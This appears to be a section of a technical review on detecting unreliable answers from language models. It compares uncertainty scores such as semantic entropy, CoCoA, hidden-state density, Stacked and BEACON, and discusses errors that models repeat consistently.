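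Distance became much less reliable when the new interventions were unlike those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed whole families of related genes from the training data, retrained the models and tested them on those families. The average correlation fell to about 0.25 in magnitude, and on RPE1 it had the wrong sign.

Accuracy guarantees also failed when the new cases differed from the labelled cases used to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues used labelled cases to choose a distance threshold meant to keep the average accuracy of accepted predictions at or above 0.30. When the labelled and new cases came from the same population, every certified threshold met the target. When they chose the threshold on the half of the interventions closest to the training data and applied it to the other half, accuracy fell below the target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and cell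 line.

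## Can the same cues flag unreliable answers from language models?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. At each step, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a loan officer asks the model when a borrower first missed a payment, and it answers "2021". It could also have written "In 2021" or "It was 2021". If the three wordings have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the model's confidence in the year is their sum, 0.9, but no single wording has a probability above 0.4.

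An answer's length also affects its probability, which is the product of its token probabilities. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes the direct effect of length.

Each of the four cues has a rough counterpart for text.

| Cue | Counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the answer, or a confidence that the model states in words | Probability depends on wording and length |
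| Local support | Density of known hidden states around the answer's | The reference set is rarely the training data |
| Neighbourhood agreement | Share of sampled answers with the same meaning | One model produces all the samples |
| Perturbation stability | Whether the answer survives a paraphrase of the prompt | A paraphrase can change the question |

Stated confidence is easy to obtain but often unreliable. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models usually stated lower confidence in hallucinated (fluent but false) answers than in correct ones, but their confidence in hallucinated answers was still high in many settings. For one configuration of a DeepSeek model, average stated confidence was nearly identical for hallucinated and correct answers.

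### Sampled answers are not independent neighbours

The usual way to measure agreement in meaning is semantic entropy. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. The semantic entropy is 0.61 if seven of ten answers give 2021 and three give 2020, and zero if all ten give 2021.

This resembles a vote among neighbours, except that the votes come from the model under test. When the bank finds ten similar past loans, their outcomes do not depend on its network. If the bank instead drew ten labels at random using the network's probabilities, 0.92 for "repaid" and 0.08 for the other outcome, about nine would be "repaid", and that share would only be a noisy estimate of the network's confidence.

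Sampling is useful for text because nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this makes the exact entropy intractable, so researchers estimate it from samples. But as the number of samples grows, the share that give a particular answer, such as 2021, approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, whether or not it is correct.

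### Early combinations: BSDetector and SPUQ

BSDetector, from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023), adds self-assessment to consistency:

C = βO + (1 − β)S

BSDetector combines two scores, O and S, into one confidence value. O measures how well sampled answers agree with the original one. S comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the scores as 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". The combined confidence is βO + (1 − β)S, so O = 0.9, S = 0.5 and β = 0.7 give 0.78. BSDetector needs only the model's text, but someone has to choose the weight β.

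*SPUQ* (2024) adds changes to the prompt. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), it rewrites the question, inserts extra tokens or rewords the system message, and can also change the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. One version compares the new answers with the original. Another averages the stated confidence over the original prompt and its *M* altered copies:

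C = (1/(*M* + 1)) Σ confidence(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the answer to prompt xᵢ, so the confidences can refer to different answers. If the model answers "2021" to one wording and "2020" to another, with a confidence of 0.9 each time, the average is still 0.9, and only the version that compares answers would detect the conflict.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) later examined whether paraphrases are a fair test. It collected 30 answers to each original prompt and 30 to an altered version, for 26 models on school statistics questions. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall. That is reassuring on average, but some alterations could still make individual questions easier or harder.

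Paraphrasing and repeated sampling also need separate controls, as with the colour changes to medical images. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested 24 combinations of prompt change, task and model. In 14, the prompt change affected answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14, its effect could not be distinguished from that of ordinary paraphrases. Paraphrases therefore seem to cause variation that repeated sampling misses, but these results do not show that this variation identifies errors.

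The effect may also depend on the form of the answer. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found smaller, mostly non-significant effects when models could write freely than when they had to answer in one token.

### CoCoA multiplies confidence and consistency

CoCoA, from Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, uses the model's token probabilities instead of its stated confidence. The method has four steps:

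1. Generate an answer y, usually by taking the most probable token at each step, and compute its uncertainty u(y). One choice is 1 minus the answer's probability.
2. Sample *M* more answers to the same prompt.
3. Use a separate model to rate the similarity sᵢ between y and each sample, from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply the uncertainty by the average dissimilarity:

U = u(y) × (1/*M*) Σ (1 − sᵢ)

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.4 and four samples have similarities of 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The uncertainty is 0.6 and the average dissimilarity is 0.4, so U = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A higher U means the answer is more suspect.

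Vashurin and colleagues derive the formula from minimum Bayes risk, which scores an answer by its expected loss against other answers from the same model. If the loss is 1 whenever two texts differ, the risk is 1 minus the answer's probability. If the loss is 1 − s, the risk is the average dissimilarity. CoCoA multiplies its two parts because its loss is defined as u(y) × (1 − s). The theory does not require this choice, but it has some empirical support, because adding the two parts worked less well.

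CoCoA multiplies uncertainties, so it behaves like an all-cue rule. If every sample matches the answer, U is zero even if the answer's probability is very low.

The tests used base (not instruction-tuned) versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The seven datasets covered question answering, translation and summarisation. The metric was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much answer quality improves as the system rejects up to half of the answers. Random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the results for Llama.

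| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Consistency part of CoCoA | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| CoCoA | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.358 |

CoCoA, which combines answer probability with consistency, beat both measures on every type of task for all three models. Its gain over answer probability was 0.114 to 0.149 in translation but only 0.034 to 0.042 in question answering, where its gain over consistency was 0.014 to 0.038. The two measures therefore provide some different evidence, but combining them helps only modestly on factual questions.

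CoCoA Light avoids sampling at the time of use. Vashurin and colleagues sampled answers to a set of unlabelled prompts, then trained a small network to predict the consistency score from the model's hidden states. CoCoA Light came close to full CoCoA's performance, so those states seem to already contain much of the useful evidence from sampling.

### Measuring the density of hidden states

Local support is difficult to measure for language models because developers rarely publish their training data, which are also enormous. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls direct estimation of the necessary statistics impractical. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, instead build a reference set from the model's own good answers:

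1. Run the model on prompts with known answers. Keep the tokens from correct responses or, for longer text, from responses that agree well enough with the reference.
2. At each layer, compute the average and covariance matrix of the hidden states of those tokens.
3. For each token in a new answer, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from its hidden state to that average.
4. Subtract the same kind of distance to a background set of generated text.
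5. Average the results over the answer's tokens, which gives one number per layer.
6. Compress these numbers to ten features, add the answer's probability, and use linear regression to predict the answer's quality.

Subtracting the background distance removes unusualness unrelated to the task. A token 50 from the good answers and 48 from the background scores only 2, while a token 50 from the good answers and 30 from the background scores 20.

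Keeping only good answers in the reference set raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets. This restriction makes the cue more like CANARY's distance to correctly classified images than like strict local support. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer first usually gave a ranking no better than chance.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with 11 datasets. The table shows PRR for Llama on the five datasets that they also used to test transfer. For the last column, the training data came only from other datasets.

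| Dataset | Answer probability | Distances | Both | Both, trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (summaries) | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

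The combination does far better than answer probability on MMLU but worse on SciQ. On TriviaQA, it improves the PRR only from 0.687 to 0.702. A linear regression on answer probability alone would keep or reverse the same ranking, so labelled data alone can't explain the gains.

The gains often depended on having labelled answers from the same task. When the training data came from other tasks, the combination did worse than answer probability on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. Another rule transferred better. It combines probability with the finished distance score instead of giving both to the regression, and it beat answer probability on four of the five datasets and scored 0.001 lower on MedQUAD.

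Anyone with access to the hidden states can compute density quickly. The two combined methods added 5.3% to 7.6% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that sampled five more answers added 315% to 700%.

### Do larger combinations work on current models?

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested combinations on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They sampled ten answers to each question, or 20 for handwritten cheques. Their "Stacked" detector is a logistic model of token probabilities, how these vary across samples, answer length and semantic disagreement. They compared it with CoCoA, with semantic scores and with TopK, a score that needs no labelled training data:

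TopK = average token entropy + variance of the samples' average log-probabilities

The seven datasets and four models provided 26 usable comparisons. Stacked came first or tied for first in 11, CoCoA in seven and TopK in five. The best version of Stacked was within 0.05 AUROC of the top method in 20 comparisons, but choosing the best of three versions after testing overstates its performance. On every dataset, the top method's 95% confidence interval overlapped that of at least one competitor.

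The advantage did not hold on GPT-5.4, the newest model, where methods without labelled training led or shared the lead on six of seven datasets. The seven AUROCs average 0.695 for TopK, 0.684 for the best version of Stacked, 0.677 for the better version of CoCoA and 0.550 for standard semantic entropy. The interface for GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term in TopK was zero. TopK's score was therefore only the variance of confidence across samples, but it still ranked errors better on average than the learned combination.

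Pawar and colleagues trained and tested Stacked on the same dataset each time, so there is no evidence yet that its weights work on a new task. The better sampling temperature also differed between tasks. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered Stacked's average AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461 on ambiguous questions, but raised it from 0.634 to 0.706 on questions that require several facts.

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its detector uses 31 features, including semantic entropy, token probabilities, agreement with a step-by-step answer and stability under a paraphrase. On seven pooled datasets, it had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. The tests used an older model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

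Most of that gain may come from telling the datasets apart. The error rate was 27% on one dataset and 85% on another. A score that ranked questions only by their dataset's error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.78, based on the dataset sizes and error rates that Bera and colleagues list. They standardised the features within each dataset, which removes differences in averages but can leave other clues to which dataset a question came from. When they trained and tested within single datasets, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.75.

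The full version of BEACON needs 28 to 30 passes through the model per question. A version with five passes and four features scored 0.780, so most of the extra passes added little.

How well simpler scores work also depends on the task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that scores based on contradictions between sampled answers were useful for short factual answers, but less useful for checking whether an answer was faithful to a supplied text. Answer probability was a strong baseline for the small open models it studied.

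### When the model repeats the same false answer

All the sampling methods work poorly when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *SAC3* (2023) gave an early example in which ChatGPT consistently answered "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" incorrectly. A consistency check can't detect such an error, or the stable but wrong predictions on retinal scans, because the answers don't vary.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly this affects detectors. They call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They tested how well detectors separated each kind of error, self-consistent or not, from correct answers. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

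| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Trained probe of hidden states | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Probes of this model and a second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

The sharp fall in semantic entropy's AUROC follows largely from the definition of the selected errors. If they all have an entropy of zero, no correct answer can score lower, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. The fall in the other scores' AUROCs is more informative, because the definition does not also require high confidence.

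Self-consistent errors may also become a larger share of all errors as models get larger. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

On some financial tasks, language models often give the same wrong answer each time they are sampled. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sampled each answer eight times and counted the cases in which all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer. On one dataset, these cases made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B. Since 82% of Qwen's answers were unanimous, about 23% of its unanimous answers were wrong. On a second dataset, where the models were more accurate, only 4% to 7% of answers were unanimous and wrong.

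Pawar and colleagues found the same problem. Among questions with a false answer, the share whose samples all had the same meaning ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Token probabilities helped with some of these, but depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the false answers with a single meaning looked more certain by TopK than the median correct answer.

Consistency among sampled answers is almost useless for flagging unreliable answers when the model's confidence is high. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested only answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. Entropy at the final layer, which also reflects the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose, scored 0.686 and 0.732. As with high-confidence image predictions, the model's full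 output was more useful than repeated tests of its answer.

Language models can give false answers even when they have the correct information. *HACK* (2025) studied such answers and found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, prompt and measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of false answers with both high probability and low semantic entropy.

A second model is closer to an independent neighbour. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of its score and the score from the first model's probe.

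For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, that model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a probe from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding one from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.874 alone, so most of the improvement came from using its evidence in place of Qwen's, not from combining the two. A bank that can afford to run the larger model on every answer might do better to have that model answer the questions.
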